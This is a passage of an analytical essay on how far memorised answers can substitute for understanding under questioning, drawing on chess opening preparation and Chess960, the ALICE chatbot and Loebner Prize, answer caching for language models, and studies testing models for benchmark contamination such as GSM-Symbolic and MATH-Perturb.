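According to the formula, a database ten times larger moves the turning point only 2.3 half-moves deeper. The storage formula gives the same gain for a tree with a branching factor of 2.7. So for a helper, the openings people play behave like a tree with two or three branches at each point, although the rules allow 20 or more.

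The gap between what is possible and what people play is even larger in Go. The board has 361 points, so if players moved at random, almost every game in a collection of 90,000 would be unique by about the third move. Kierulf (2017) found in *Moves to Unique Game* that half of the professional games in a collection of about that size were still following an earlier game at move 11.

### How long real games stay in the tree

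In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) compared 76,562 games from 2008 with the tree of known openings in a commercial chess program. The players ranged from average competitors to masters. The games stayed in the tree for an average of 16.8 half-moves, or just over eight moves by each side.

Chassy and Gobet give the average, spread and skewness for each level of player. Fitting a skewed bell curve (a Pearson type III distribution) to these figures gives an estimate of how many games were still in the tree at each depth:

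| Still in the tree after | Average players | Masters | All players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 5 | 79% | 90% | 87% |
| Move 10 | 17% | 38% | 31% |
| Move 15 | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| Move 20 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The bottom-right figure is a direct count. The curve predicts 0.3%, so the fit is reasonable even at that depth.

These figures also give the coverage at each half-move, the chance that a game still in the tree stays there. For all players, coverage averages about 99% over the first five moves, 90% over the next five, 82% over moves 11 to 15 and 79% over moves 16 to 20. If it had stayed at its initial level, 58% of games would still have been in the tree at move 20. An examiner who estimates coverage from opening questions alone can therefore greatly overestimate how long a tree will last.

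Preparation has deepened slowly. Sonas (2011), in *Sonas: what exactly is the problem of draws – Part 2*, calculated the average half-move at which a master game reached a position no master had reached before. It was 13 in the 1880s, 21 in 2000 and 22 in 2010. In games between the world's top 20 players, it was about 26. The average also varied by opening, from about 20 to 39.

*The Agadmator Index* finds that 96.4% of 4.5 million games eventually reached a position that had not occurred in any earlier game in the database. The share was 98.9% for games from 2020 onwards, so the much larger number of past games has not made games less likely to reach a new position.

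Coverage can recover near the end of a game. Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games by choosing among a chess program's three best moves, and compared the positions with 2.7 million master games. Coverage was lowest around move 30 and began to rise again around move 49. By then, some games had few enough pieces left to appear in *tablebases*, which store every position with seven or fewer pieces.

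### What a player has to memorise

Chassy and Gobet estimate the size of a master's tree by assuming the player learns one reply to each of three plausible moves by the opponent. A tree 18 half-moves deep then contains 39,364 moves for White and 59,046 for Black, or about 98,000 in all.

This total includes the opponent's moves. The stored answers are only the player's own moves, which number

- 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^8 = 9,841 as White
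- 3 + 9 + 27 + … + 3^9 = 29,523 as Black.

That makes 39,364 answers. Each extra move by both sides roughly triples the number.

The estimate depends heavily on how many opposing moves are plausible at each turn. If there are two instead of three, Chassy and Gobet's total falls from about 98,000 to 3,577. If there are 20, the last level of Black's tree alone would hold 20^9, or 512 billion, replies. A person can memorise a useful tree only because most opponents avoid bad moves.

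Merging sequences that reach the same position only slightly reduces the number of entries to store for standard openings. *Slow structures, fast degrees of freedom, and the morphology of chess openings* (2026) analyses a catalogue of named openings and finds 682 different sequences of ten half-moves, which lead to 619 positions. A helper who stored positions instead of sequences would need 9% fewer entries.

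### Leaving the tree on purpose

How long a memorised tree lasts depends on whether the opponent plays common moves or deliberately picks rare ones. Suppose that at each turn opponents usually play one move 70% of the time, another 25% and a third 5%, and the tree covers only the first two. Against an opponent who follows these habits, the tree has a 63% chance (0.95^9) of lasting nine such turns. An opponent who wants to escape the preparation can play the third move on the first turn. The coverage of a store of prepared answers likewise depends on how the examiner chooses questions.

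Rare moves are often rare because they are weaker. *Opening novelty rates of the 2024 Candidates* reports that many top players now prepare slightly inferior moves to take their opponents out of preparation. The analysis covers the tournament that decides who challenges the world champion, and counts a new move as a novelty if it lowers a chess program's evaluation of the player's position by less than 0.7 pawns. Only one game in the tournament had no novelty.

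Barthelemy (2025) reports in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* that the program Stockfish gives White an advantage of 0.28 pawns at the start of a normal game. A White player who conceded 0.7 pawns would therefore be worse off than Black, and would need the surprise to cause a bigger mistake from Black.

An examiner faces a similar choice, since a rare question is useful only if an honest solver can still answer it. Asking for the name of a variable in line 212 of a program would probably take a coached examinee outside the prepared tree, but someone who understood the program might not remember the name either.

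A surprise move helps most early in the game, when it bypasses most of the opponent's memorised tree. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) finds that after half-moves 16 to 20, positions recur too rarely for people to memorise and analyse them in advance, so a player who waits that long to surprise an opponent gains little. One rare move also tends to lead to others. *Innovation and Nested Preferential Growth in Chess Playing Behavior* (Perotti, Jo and colleagues, 2013) found that players are more likely to try something new after a less popular sequence of moves.

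In chess, unlike in an examination, the opponent may have prepared too. Chassy and Gobet note that new moves often come from study at home. The player who makes the new move may still be following a memorised tree when the other player has to start thinking.

### Drawing the starting position at random

The former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed a more drastic remedy in 1996. In *Chess960*, also called Fischer Random or Freestyle chess, a random draw shortly before play sets the order of the pieces behind the pawns. Each side's bishops must stand on opposite-coloured squares, its king must stand between its rooks, and Black's arrangement must mirror White's. There are 16 ways to place the bishops, then six to place the queen and ten to place the knights. The king and rooks can then go in only one order, so there are 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions.

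Choosing one of the 960 starting positions takes log₂ 960, or 9.9, bits of randomness, which by Shieber's estimate is about as much information as two English words contain. But a master who wanted to prepare equally deeply for every start would need 960 × 39,364, or about 38 million, answers. A master who could still memorise only 39,364 would have 41 for each start. With three plausible opposing moves at each turn, those 41 would last two or three moves instead of nine.

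The random draw works by making the helper prepare 960 trees, one for each starting position, of which the player will use only one. It has to happen late, because a helper who knew the position a day earlier could concentrate on that tree. Barthelemy finds that the number of reachable positions grows at almost the same rate from every start, so the draw doesn't make the game itself branch faster.

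The factor of 960 is an upper limit. Every start has a mirror image, with left and right reversed, in which only castling (a special move of the king and a rook) works differently, so a helper could reuse much of one tree for the other. General advice, such as bringing pieces out quickly and protecting the king, also works from any start. It is closer to a stored procedure than to a list of answers.

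Randomising the start can make the test less fair. Stockfish favours White in 959 of the 960 positions, by 0.33 pawns on average and by as much as 0.81. The largest figure is unreliable, since a deeper search reduces it to about 0.5. Barthelemy also measures how hard it is to find the best moves, by assigning each decision a cost of

log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10)) bits

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best moves in hundredths of a pawn. Two equally good moves cost one bit, while a gap of half a pawn costs almost nothing. Over the first ten moves by each side, the total ranges from 2.6 to 17.2 bits, with 11.2 for the normal start.

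Under this measure, a choice between two equally good moves counts as difficult even though neither is a mistake. The measure probably reflects hesitation better than the risk of a mistake, and Barthelemy finds that players tend to think longer when the total is high. Organisers can reduce unfairness by having opponents play each starting position twice, once with each colour. An examiner who draws topics at random also risks unfairness if some are much harder than others.

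Players and organisers have embraced the random start. The Freestyle Chess Grand Slam Tour brought the game wider attention in 2025, and ChessBase's *Quo vadis, Fischer Random Chess?* (2026) describes the game's growing popularity and sponsors willing to fund large prizes. Two players qualified for the February 2027 world championships through 19 weeks of online play, according to ChessBase's *Pranav Venkatesh and Anna Muzychuk qualify for 2027 FIDE Freestyle Chess World Championships* (2026).

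The results are much weaker evidence of how far drawing the starting position at random reduces the value of preparation. At a Chess960 tournament in Biel in July 2026, two players tied for first with 4½ points from seven games, and fifth place was only half a point behind (ChessBase, *Biel Masters*, 2026). Such a close finish could easily be chance. If wins, draws and losses were equally likely, a player's score over seven games would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Barthelemy's calculations compare starting positions, not prepared and unprepared players, so they don't directly test his conclusion that Chess960 neutralises preparation. A direct test would compare the same players' early mistakes in normal chess and Chess960.

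### Playing on without the tree

A chess player who runs out of memorised moves can still play well. Chassy and Gobet cite an experiment in which specialists in particular openings did better in positions from those openings than in unfamiliar ones, by about 200 rating points. That is roughly the gap between a grandmaster and a master. If two players were otherwise equal, a 200-point advantage would give one of them about 76% of the points. The experiment tested memory and problem-solving, so the effect over a whole game may be different.

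Even well-prepared players make most of their moves after their memorised tree ends. Games in Chassy and Gobet's sample lasted 79 half-moves on average, and about 62 of those came after the last known move. A coached examinee who had only stored answers would have nothing to say once the questions went beyond them.

Pleiss and colleagues found something closer to this in language models. Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, suggested illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions and 52% of positions with randomly placed pieces. The rules were the same in both, so a player who had fully learned them should not have failed so often in the random positions. More reasoning greatly reduced such errors in another model, GPT-5. The quality of the legal moves is harder to interpret, because even a specialised chess program made larger errors in the random positions.

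Leaving the tree first is also weak evidence about who knows more. In Chassy and Gobet's sample, the stronger player was the first to leave in 47% of games. Some of these players had forgotten the known move or never learned it, while others had found a move they preferred. The moves that follow are better evidence of whether the player understands the position.

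## Preparing for likely questions: the ALICE chatbot and language models that answer in advance

People keep choosing the same few ways to begin a conversation out of a vast number of possibilities. Richard Wallace relied on this habit when he built ALICE, a chatbot whose replies people wrote in advance. ALICE won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing Test, in 2000 and 2001. The judges ranked it as the most human of the programs, but below the people taking part.

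### How ALICE finds a reply

Wallace's *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E* describes a store of about 41,000 *categories*, compared with about 200 in ELIZA. Each category pairs a reply with a pattern that the user's message has to match. A pattern can contain wildcards that match any words, so one category can cover a huge number of messages. For example, any message that begins "I need help" gets the reply "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?", whatever the user needs help with.

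Some categories rewrite the message instead of answering it. ALICE turns "Do you know who Socrates is?" into "Who is Socrates?" and then looks for a reply to that, so one written reply covers both questions. If nothing more specific matches, a catch-all category picks a random line from a list that includes "How old are you?" and "What's your favorite movie?". These lines steer the user back to subjects that have prepared replies.

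ALICE keeps its patterns in a tree whose branches are the successive words of one message, not the turns of a conversation. It remembers very little of the conversation. It can use its own last sentence and the current topic, and it can store a few facts such as the user's name. If it has just asked "Do you like movies?" and the user says yes, it can ask which movie is their favourite.

Wallace argues that small talk rarely needs more than this. In his experience, most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning that each reply depends only on the previous message, or occasionally the previous two. A store of replies for such conversations can stay small however long they last. Wallace makes an exception for highly structured dialogue, such as that in courtrooms and classrooms. An oral examination is much closer to those than to small talk.

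### How few things people say

The psychologist Steven Pinker estimated that a speaker has about ten sensible choices for each word, which gives about 10^20 possible sentences of 20 words. Wallace found far less variety in the messages people sent to ALICE. About 2,000 words covered 95% of all first words, each first word was followed by just under two different words on average, and the number of choices kept falling after that. Even with two choices for every later word, there would be only 2,000 × 2^19, or about a billion, sentences of 20 words, and a helper could store a reply to each.

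This average probably makes the task look easier than it is. It seems to weight every first word equally, so a rare word that someone used once, with one continuation, counts as much as "I" or "you", which have many continuations and begin far more messages.

Wallace told Slashdot in 2002 that almost everything people say to ALICE falls into about 45,000 categories. This way of counting is generous because the catch-all category matches any message, and Wallace acknowledges that a significant share of messages usually end up there. If a user asks about carried digits and ALICE replies "What's your sign?", the message counts as matched even though the question wasn't answered.

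Wallace's method of choosing what to prepare is more useful to a helper than his totals. He found that people are "notoriously bad at predicting" what users will say, so he read logs of real conversations and wrote replies to the most common unanswered messages first. More than 500 volunteers contributed to the project. A helper preparing someone for an examination would do better with transcripts of past examinations than with a list of imagined questions. Wallace thinks teachers work the same way, since students constantly ask the same few questions, above all "Will this be on the test?"

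### What happened on follow-ups

A short memory limits what a stored reply can do. Wallace gives the categories that let ALICE respond to knock-knock jokes. Once ALICE has said "Orange who?", almost any message triggers the reply "Ha ha very funny", so it would give that reply even if the user dropped the joke and said that the building was on fire.

Bhargava, who tested several prize-winning chatbots for a university course, found that ALICE could retain a fact but not draw a conclusion from it. After she told it her date of birth, it could not calculate her age and needed her to supply it. Calculating an age from a birth date held in a register requires a stored procedure for subtraction.

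When programs of this kind had no prepared answer, they often gave a vague or evasive reply. At the 2001 contest, a judge asked one program whether it knew what a non sequitur was, and it said that it did but that the answer was a trade secret. The programs were far too clumsy to fool the judges, according to the International Herald Tribune (2001), which also reported this exchange. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) includes another example, from the selection round for the 2018 contest. A chatbot called Aidan scored 2 for its reply to "Good afternoon". When asked next whether it consented to a recording of the conversation, it replied "really, tell me more" and scored 0.

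Longer conversations made these gaps easier to notice. In 2006 the contest had four judges and 25-minute conversations. MIT Technology Review's *how to be human* (2006) reports that the most apparent weakness was that the programs could not keep a conversation flowing for very long.

### How the rules protected the programs

Some programs still convinced judges, especially at the first contest, in 1991, which Shieber, one of the referees, describes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass an unrestricted test, so they required judges to keep to a single topic that the program's author had chosen and to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". They also chose judges with no expertise in computing. Equipment trouble cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven.

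Five of the ten judges mistook the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation". When a judge complained that it was being difficult, it repeated the complaint back with the pronouns swapped, some of them wrongly. Such a reply would have exposed the program on a topic like burgundy wine, but a judge could take it as whimsy. Shieber thought the choice of topic was an artful dodge that deserved to win.

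After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, then asking the same question several times. Both test how the program handles earlier parts of the conversation, and both would have broken the rule against trickery.

That rule probably protected the programs more than the limit on topics did, because almost any subject can come up naturally in a conversation about any topic. A judge asked one of the human participants, whose topic was Shakespeare, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees spent some time discussing whether a judge whose topic was Washington could ask about marmosets in the zoo. Shieber concludes that restricting the subject of a conversation does little to restrict the abilities needed to take part in it.

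The contest had dropped the limit on topics by the time ALICE won. In 2001 each judge still had only about 15 minutes with each of ten terminals, and one judge ranked ALICE above one of the two people. But the judges knew they were looking for programs, and Wallace notes that such judges question more aggressively than people do in ordinary conversation. ALICE's developers had prepared for what ordinary users said, so its coverage was probably lower in the contest than online.

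### Coverage when some questions are much commoner than others

Wallace noticed that the messages people sent to ALICE roughly followed *Zipf's law*, under which the commonest item turns up twice as often as the second commonest and three times as often as the third. In general, the r-th commonest has a probability proportional to 1/r. If there are N possible questions, the probabilities add up to 1 when

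probability of the r-th commonest question = 1 / (r × H_N)

where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. A helper who prepares the w commonest questions therefore has coverage of H_w / H_N.

With 10,000 possible questions, H_N is about 9.79. The 10 most common questions give 30% coverage, the 100 most common give 53%, and the 1,000 most common give 76%. Each tenfold increase in the list adds about 23 percentage points, so the helper can cover a large share by preparing for a few questions but needs about 6,130 to reach 95%.

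Wallace's figure, that 2,000 first words cover 95% of messages, is more favourable than Zipf's law would suggest. Under that law, 2,000 words would cover that share only if people used no more than about 3,100 different first words in all. People typing freely, with spelling mistakes, almost certainly use more, so the rare words must be rarer than the law predicts.

Follow-ups make the calculation much less favourable. Suppose that the examiner can ask any of 10,000 questions at each turn, that Zipf's law applies every time, and that each answer depends on the whole sequence of questions so far. The helper can store M = 10^9 answers and spreads them evenly over a tree of depth d, ignoring the much smaller number of answers at earlier levels. The helper can then prepare for w = M^(1/d) questions at each turn, and the survival probability is

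(H_w / H_N)^d.

At depth 3, the helper can prepare 1,000 questions per turn (w = 1,000) and coverage is 76%, so the examinee's chance of surviving all three turns is 0.76^3, or about 45%. At depth 6, the helper can prepare only about 32 questions per turn, and coverage falls to 41%. Greater depth hurts the helper because the examinee has to survive more questions and is less likely to survive each one.

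| Depth | Questions prepared per turn | Survival, even tree | Survival, likeliest paths | Survival if all questions are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 45% | 76% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 32 | 0.5% | 2% | 1 in 10^15 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 1 in 10^27 |

The fourth column is for a helper who varies the number of questions prepared at each turn. The probability of a whole path is proportional to 1 divided by the product of its ranks. At depth 9, an even tree with ten questions at every turn includes the path on which the examiner asks the tenth most common question nine times in a row. It omits the path on which the examiner asks the most common question eight times and then the eleventh most common, although that path is about 91 million times more likely. A helper who instead stores the billion most likely paths is about six times more likely to have prepared the examiner's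 path at depth 9, but the chance is still only about 1 in 8,000.

Storing a thousand times as many answers raises survival in an even tree of depth 6 only from 0.5% to 2.2%.

The examiner also gains surprisingly little from having more questions available if the new ones are rare. Increasing the number of possible questions from 10,000 to a million lowers survival at depth 3 in an even tree only from 45% to 14%. If all million were equally likely, survival would be one in a billion. An examiner who draws questions uniformly, as an auditor does with the blocks of a file, therefore removes most of the helper's advantage.

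These figures assume that the helper knows the most common questions at every point in the tree. It can learn the common opening questions from logs, because many people ask them. Logs help much less with the sixth question on a particular path, because few or no earlier conversations will have followed the same path that far. Real survival at depth 6 should therefore be lower than in the table, unless the same answers work on many of the paths.

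### Language models that prepare before the question

Writing ALICE's replies took hundreds of people several years. A language model can now read the material an examination will cover and prepare for questions about it in a single session. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind in *Sleep-time Compute*. They developed it to make models faster and cheaper, not to deceive anyone.

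They split each of several thousand school mathematics problems into a *context* and a final question. They did the same with 60 problems from the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The method has two stages:

1. Before the question arrives, the model reads the context, tries to predict what someone might ask, and works out results that could be useful. It may rewrite its notes up to ten times.
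2. When the question arrives, the model answers it using the notes, with a much smaller allowance for reasoning.

With the notes, models needed about a fifth as much reasoning after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. But OpenAI's o1 gained little on the competition problems, and models allowed a lot of reasoning on the school problems did slightly better without notes. Lin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant notes distracted the models.

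A model can use the same advance work to answer several questions. In one problem, Sofia collects toys for her brother and finally buys a tube of bouncy balls, bringing the total to 320. If the model has already worked out that the other toys total 271, it can immediately say how many items she had before buying the tube, and that the tube held 49 balls. With ten questions about each context, preparing in advance cut the average cost per question by up to a factor of 2.5, assuming that reasoning costs ten times as much while a user is waiting as it does beforehand.

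Lin and colleagues sorted the school problems into five groups by how predictable the question was, measured by the probability that another language model, Llama 2, assigned to it given the context. The advantage of preparing grew as the questions became more predictable. The most predictable question in one set follows a description of a field of grapes and its yearly harvest, and asks how many grapes the owner can pick in two years.

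In the same set, the least predictable question is about two people who have 199 minutes to walk to a shop. The context gives the times for several stages of the walk, and the question adds that they have already wasted 48 minutes getting coffee. A model could have stored the answer in advance only by guessing both the coffee and the 48 minutes. But it could have calculated beforehand that the stages take 90 minutes and leave 109 to spare, so that only one subtraction remained.

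The method therefore works differently from an answer tree. Lin and colleagues also asked models to guess the question from the context and commit to a final answer, as a helper with finished answers must. The models did significantly worse this way than when they prepared notes. Notes are useful for questions nobody predicted exactly, but only if the examinee can do the remaining work, which for the 109 minutes requires understanding subtraction.

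In a further test, with only 33 tasks, a model had to add features to two real software projects after studying earlier changes to them. Lin and colleagues scored it on whether it edited the right files. Preparation reduced the work needed after the request by up to a third when the model was allowed little work at that stage, but made the results worse when it was allowed a lot. All these experiments had one period of preparation followed by one request, and Lin and colleagues leave conversations with several rounds to future work. The results therefore give little evidence of how long notes would stay useful against an examiner who kept introducing new material.

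### How often a stored answer fits

Companies that run language models also store finished answers. A *semantic cache* saves the model's replies and reuses one, without running the model, when a new message is close enough in meaning to an old one. Such a match is called a *hit*. Because these systems handle many conversations, they provide some of the best measurements of how many messages stored answers can cover.

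Preparing answers in advance looks promising for single questions. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (Atalar, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 31% of ChatGPT users' queries resemble earlier ones. Stored answers could serve at most that share, since a similar question may need a different answer. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" barely changes the numerical summary that a cache uses to compare messages, but it can make the stored reply wrong.

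A cache that compares only the latest messages returns wrong answers when similar questions come up in different conversations, so *ContextCache* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also compares the earlier dialogue. Atalar and colleagues measured this problem by finding identical messages with different histories, such as "Yes, that's right" from two people booking cinema tickets. A reply from one conversation was acceptable in the other only 45% of the time in ticket bookings and 22% in mathematics tutoring.

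Stored replies can answer hardly any follow-ups in open-ended chat. Atalar and colleagues sampled 52,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and searched for the closest match to each follow-up in another conversation. When at least 80% of the replies returned had to be acceptable, caches of stored replies could answer only 1% to 2% of follow-ups. This result fits poorly with Wallace's claim that casual conversation is nearly stateless, although people ask ChatGPT for much more specific things than they asked ALICE.

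The main tests therefore used ticket bookings and tutoring, where conversations follow a common course. The tutoring data contained five conversations about each of 440 problems. Another language model judged whether each reused reply was acceptable. On the tutoring data, it accepted 98% of replies from identical contexts and 2.7% of replies chosen at random, so it could at least distinguish these extremes.

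The table gives results for caches that could reuse replies only from other conversations, the same restriction a helper working in advance would face. Each cache started empty and filled as conversations arrived. All figures are shares of all messages.

| Cache | Bookings: hits | Bookings: acceptable replies | Tutoring: hits | Tutoring: acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atalar and colleagues' method, 1,000 replies | 27.8% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 16.5% |
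| ContextCache, 1,000 replies | 16.0% | 12.9% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Amazon's ElastiCache method, 1,000 replies | 16.4% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Amazon's ElastiCache method, no size limit | 23.4% | 21.4% | 84.6% | 41.7% |

A hit rate can overstate an examinee's coverage, because only acceptable replies count towards it. In the bottom row, the ElastiCache method had no size limit and found a stored reply for 84.6% of tutoring messages, but about half of those replies were unacceptable.

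If coverage were 41.7% at every turn, a coached examinee would have about a 7% chance of surviving three questions and less than a 1% chance of surviving six. Follow-ups alone would probably expose the examinee sooner, because opening messages raise the average. They make up about a fifth of the tutoring messages, and students working on the same problem share many of them. But successes may cluster in conversations that closely resemble an earlier one, and some examinees would then last much longer than the formula predicts.

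Past conversations are much more useful when they are about the same problem. Excluding very close matches, the judge accepted 55% to 64% of tutoring replies from another conversation about the same problem, but only 9% to 15% of replies from conversations about a different problem. A helper with transcripts of other students defending the same assignment therefore has a large advantage over one with a general collection.

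Closeness in meaning is a weak guide to whether a cached reply will fit. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable match, it ranked the acceptable one higher 62% to 74% of the time, depending on the type of conversation, compared with 50% for guessing. Atalar and colleagues trained a model on the judge's verdicts to predict which replies would be unacceptable, so that the cache could withhold them. On ticket bookings, this raised the share of follow-ups the cache could serve from 17% to 39%, with the same requirement that 80% of replies be acceptable.

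When a cache doesn't use a stored reply, it passes the message to a language model to write a new one, but a coached examinee has nobody to pass the question to. An examinee who knew that a stored answer didn't fit could say "I'm not sure" instead of something absurd, but an examiner who heard that after most follow-ups would soon become suspicious.

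## Changed questions: testing language models for memorised answers

Companies measure language models with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training text. The model is then like a candidate who has seen a leaked question bank, even if nobody meant to leak it.

An examiner can look for stored answers by changing the questions, but can ask only a limited number and so has to choose which changes to make. Suppose an examinee has memorised a method for one kind of problem and uses it even when it doesn't apply. Twenty versions of the problem with different numbers would not reveal this, because the method gets them all right. If the examiner instead changes the conditions in five of the twenty so that the method fails, and the examinee gets each of those wrong half the time, the chance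 that it answers all five correctly and escapes detection is 0.5^5, or about 3%.

### What each kind of change defeats

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes two opposite tests. One changes the question's meaning with a small edit. A model that reasons should then give a new answer, but one that relies on memory may repeat the old one. The other test rewords the question without changing its meaning. A model that reasons should still give the same answer, but one that relies on memory may no longer recognise the question.

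In one example problem, someone has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The tube therefore held 14 balls.

| Change | Example | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Describe the same toys in different sentences | Answers the examinee finds by recognising the text |
| Numbers | Make the total 80, so the answer is 32 | Stored final answers |
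| Conditions | Say that the 62 leaves out the rings, so the answer is 23 | A stored method used out of habit |
| Task | Say that the tube held 14 balls and ask for the number of blocks | A stored method that works in only one direction |

New numbers don't defeat a stored procedure, as Levesque's adding pamphlet showed.

A change can also make the question harder. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests models on reworded questions and on versions that describe a person or thing indirectly instead of naming it. With the indirect versions, the model first has to work out who or what the question is about, so a wrong answer might come from failing at that step rather than from lacking a memorised answer.

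### GSM-Symbolic: new numbers in old problems

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024). Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. They then filled in the blanks to generate 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 questions in total.

Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions. Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1, a small open model, fell from 42% to 30.5%, while GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

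Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. With clauses like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1% and that of Phi-3-mini, a small model, to 18%. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

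Critics first objected to the statistics. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that a score on 100 original questions is uncertain. Allowing for this, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results, for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, may be clerical errors, because the published table gives each model exactly the same score on the new versions as its separately tuned edition.

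Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact, and they accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions. However, an analysis in ICLR Blogposts that compared seven models from different families together found some evidence of a general drop. The objection also doesn't apply to the results for irrelevant clauses, which made every model significantly worse.

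Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Eight models changed significantly. For five of those eight, the change stopped being significant under each of four other prompt formats. The drop may still have been there, since a test based on 100 problems can easily miss a drop of a few points.

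### Why more versions add so little

The 5,000 questions are much less informative than 5,000 different problems would be, because a model that misunderstands one problem will probably get most of its 50 versions wrong. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which also used 100 GSM8K templates, also says that making its results more precise would require more templates, not more versions of each.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information the extra versions add. With T templates and n versions of each, the questions are worth about

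T × n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between results on two versions of the same problem. If ρ is 0.5 (an illustrative figure), 100 templates with 50 versions each are worth about 196 independent questions. Even an unlimited number of versions would be worth only 200. An examiner could learn as much from one version each of 200 different problems.

### Estimating the memorised share

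The two scores can give a rough estimate of how many original questions a model has memorised. Suppose it has memorised a share m of them and always gets those right. It has to work out the others, and it gets them right as often as it gets the variants right. If its accuracy is a on the originals and v on the variants, then

a = m + (1 − m)v, which gives m = (a − v) / (1 − v).

A model that scores 90% on the originals and 80% on the variants would have memorised half of the originals (0.1 / 0.2). But memory adds only ten percentage points to its score, because the model could have solved most of the memorised questions anyway.

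The table applies the formula to some of the scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Estimated memorised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 2% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 45% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | below zero |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 33% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 17% |

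The estimate is very unstable for strong models because 1 − v is small. One more or fewer right answer among the 100 originals would change o1-preview's figure by 14 percentage points. The standard error from those 100 questions alone is about 27 points, so 45% is compatible with no memorisation.

The most doubtful assumption is that the variants are no harder than the originals. In the 90% and 80% example, if the variants' extra difficulty lowers the model's score by five points, the 90% should be compared with 85%, and the estimated memorised share falls from a half to a third. If it lowers the score by ten points, the estimate falls to zero.

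The GSM-Symbolic variants do seem harder. Długosz and colleagues found that they contain larger numbers than the originals and that, after allowing for this, the drop was no longer statistically significant in about half of the affected models. In the toy problem, for example, the original total is 62, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500, so it cannot reproduce the original question. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. If every template had the same effect, adding those 4.5 points to the model's score on the variants would reduce its estimated memorised share from 33% to 10%.

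Relaxing the other assumptions can raise or lower the estimate. If the model recalls memorised answers correctly only 95% of the time, the denominator becomes 0.95 − v, and the share in the 90% and 80% example rises from a half to two thirds. If the memorised questions are unusually hard, the share is smaller. For example, if the model gets only 60% of their variants right, memorising a quarter of the originals would produce the same two scores.

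*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) looks for memorised text more directly, using a score designed to show whether a passage was in a model's training data. The score flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8K problems, depending on which of four small models was tested. It flagged none of the versions that kept the original wording and numbers but redefined the arithmetic operations, which changed the solutions. A model may have been trained on a problem without being able to recall the answer, so these percentages are not direct estimates of m.

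### MATH-Perturb: changing the method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates changes to a problem's numbers from changes to the method needed to solve it. Mathematically trained PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 problems, chosen from the hardest in MATH, a benchmark of American school competition questions. The original method still works on the *simple* version, but a small edit stops it from working on the *hard* version. Both versions have a different answer from the original.

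| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The formula for the memorised share does not work here. For o1-mini, it gives a negative share with the simple versions and 73% with the hard ones, although the original problems are the same. Huang and colleagues deliberately made the hard versions more difficult, so much of the drop is not due to memory.

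The researchers read 20 wrong answers from each model and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. These percentages are rough because the samples are small. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the problem asks for the probability that the second sits next to both the first and the third, which is 1/36. Claude sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

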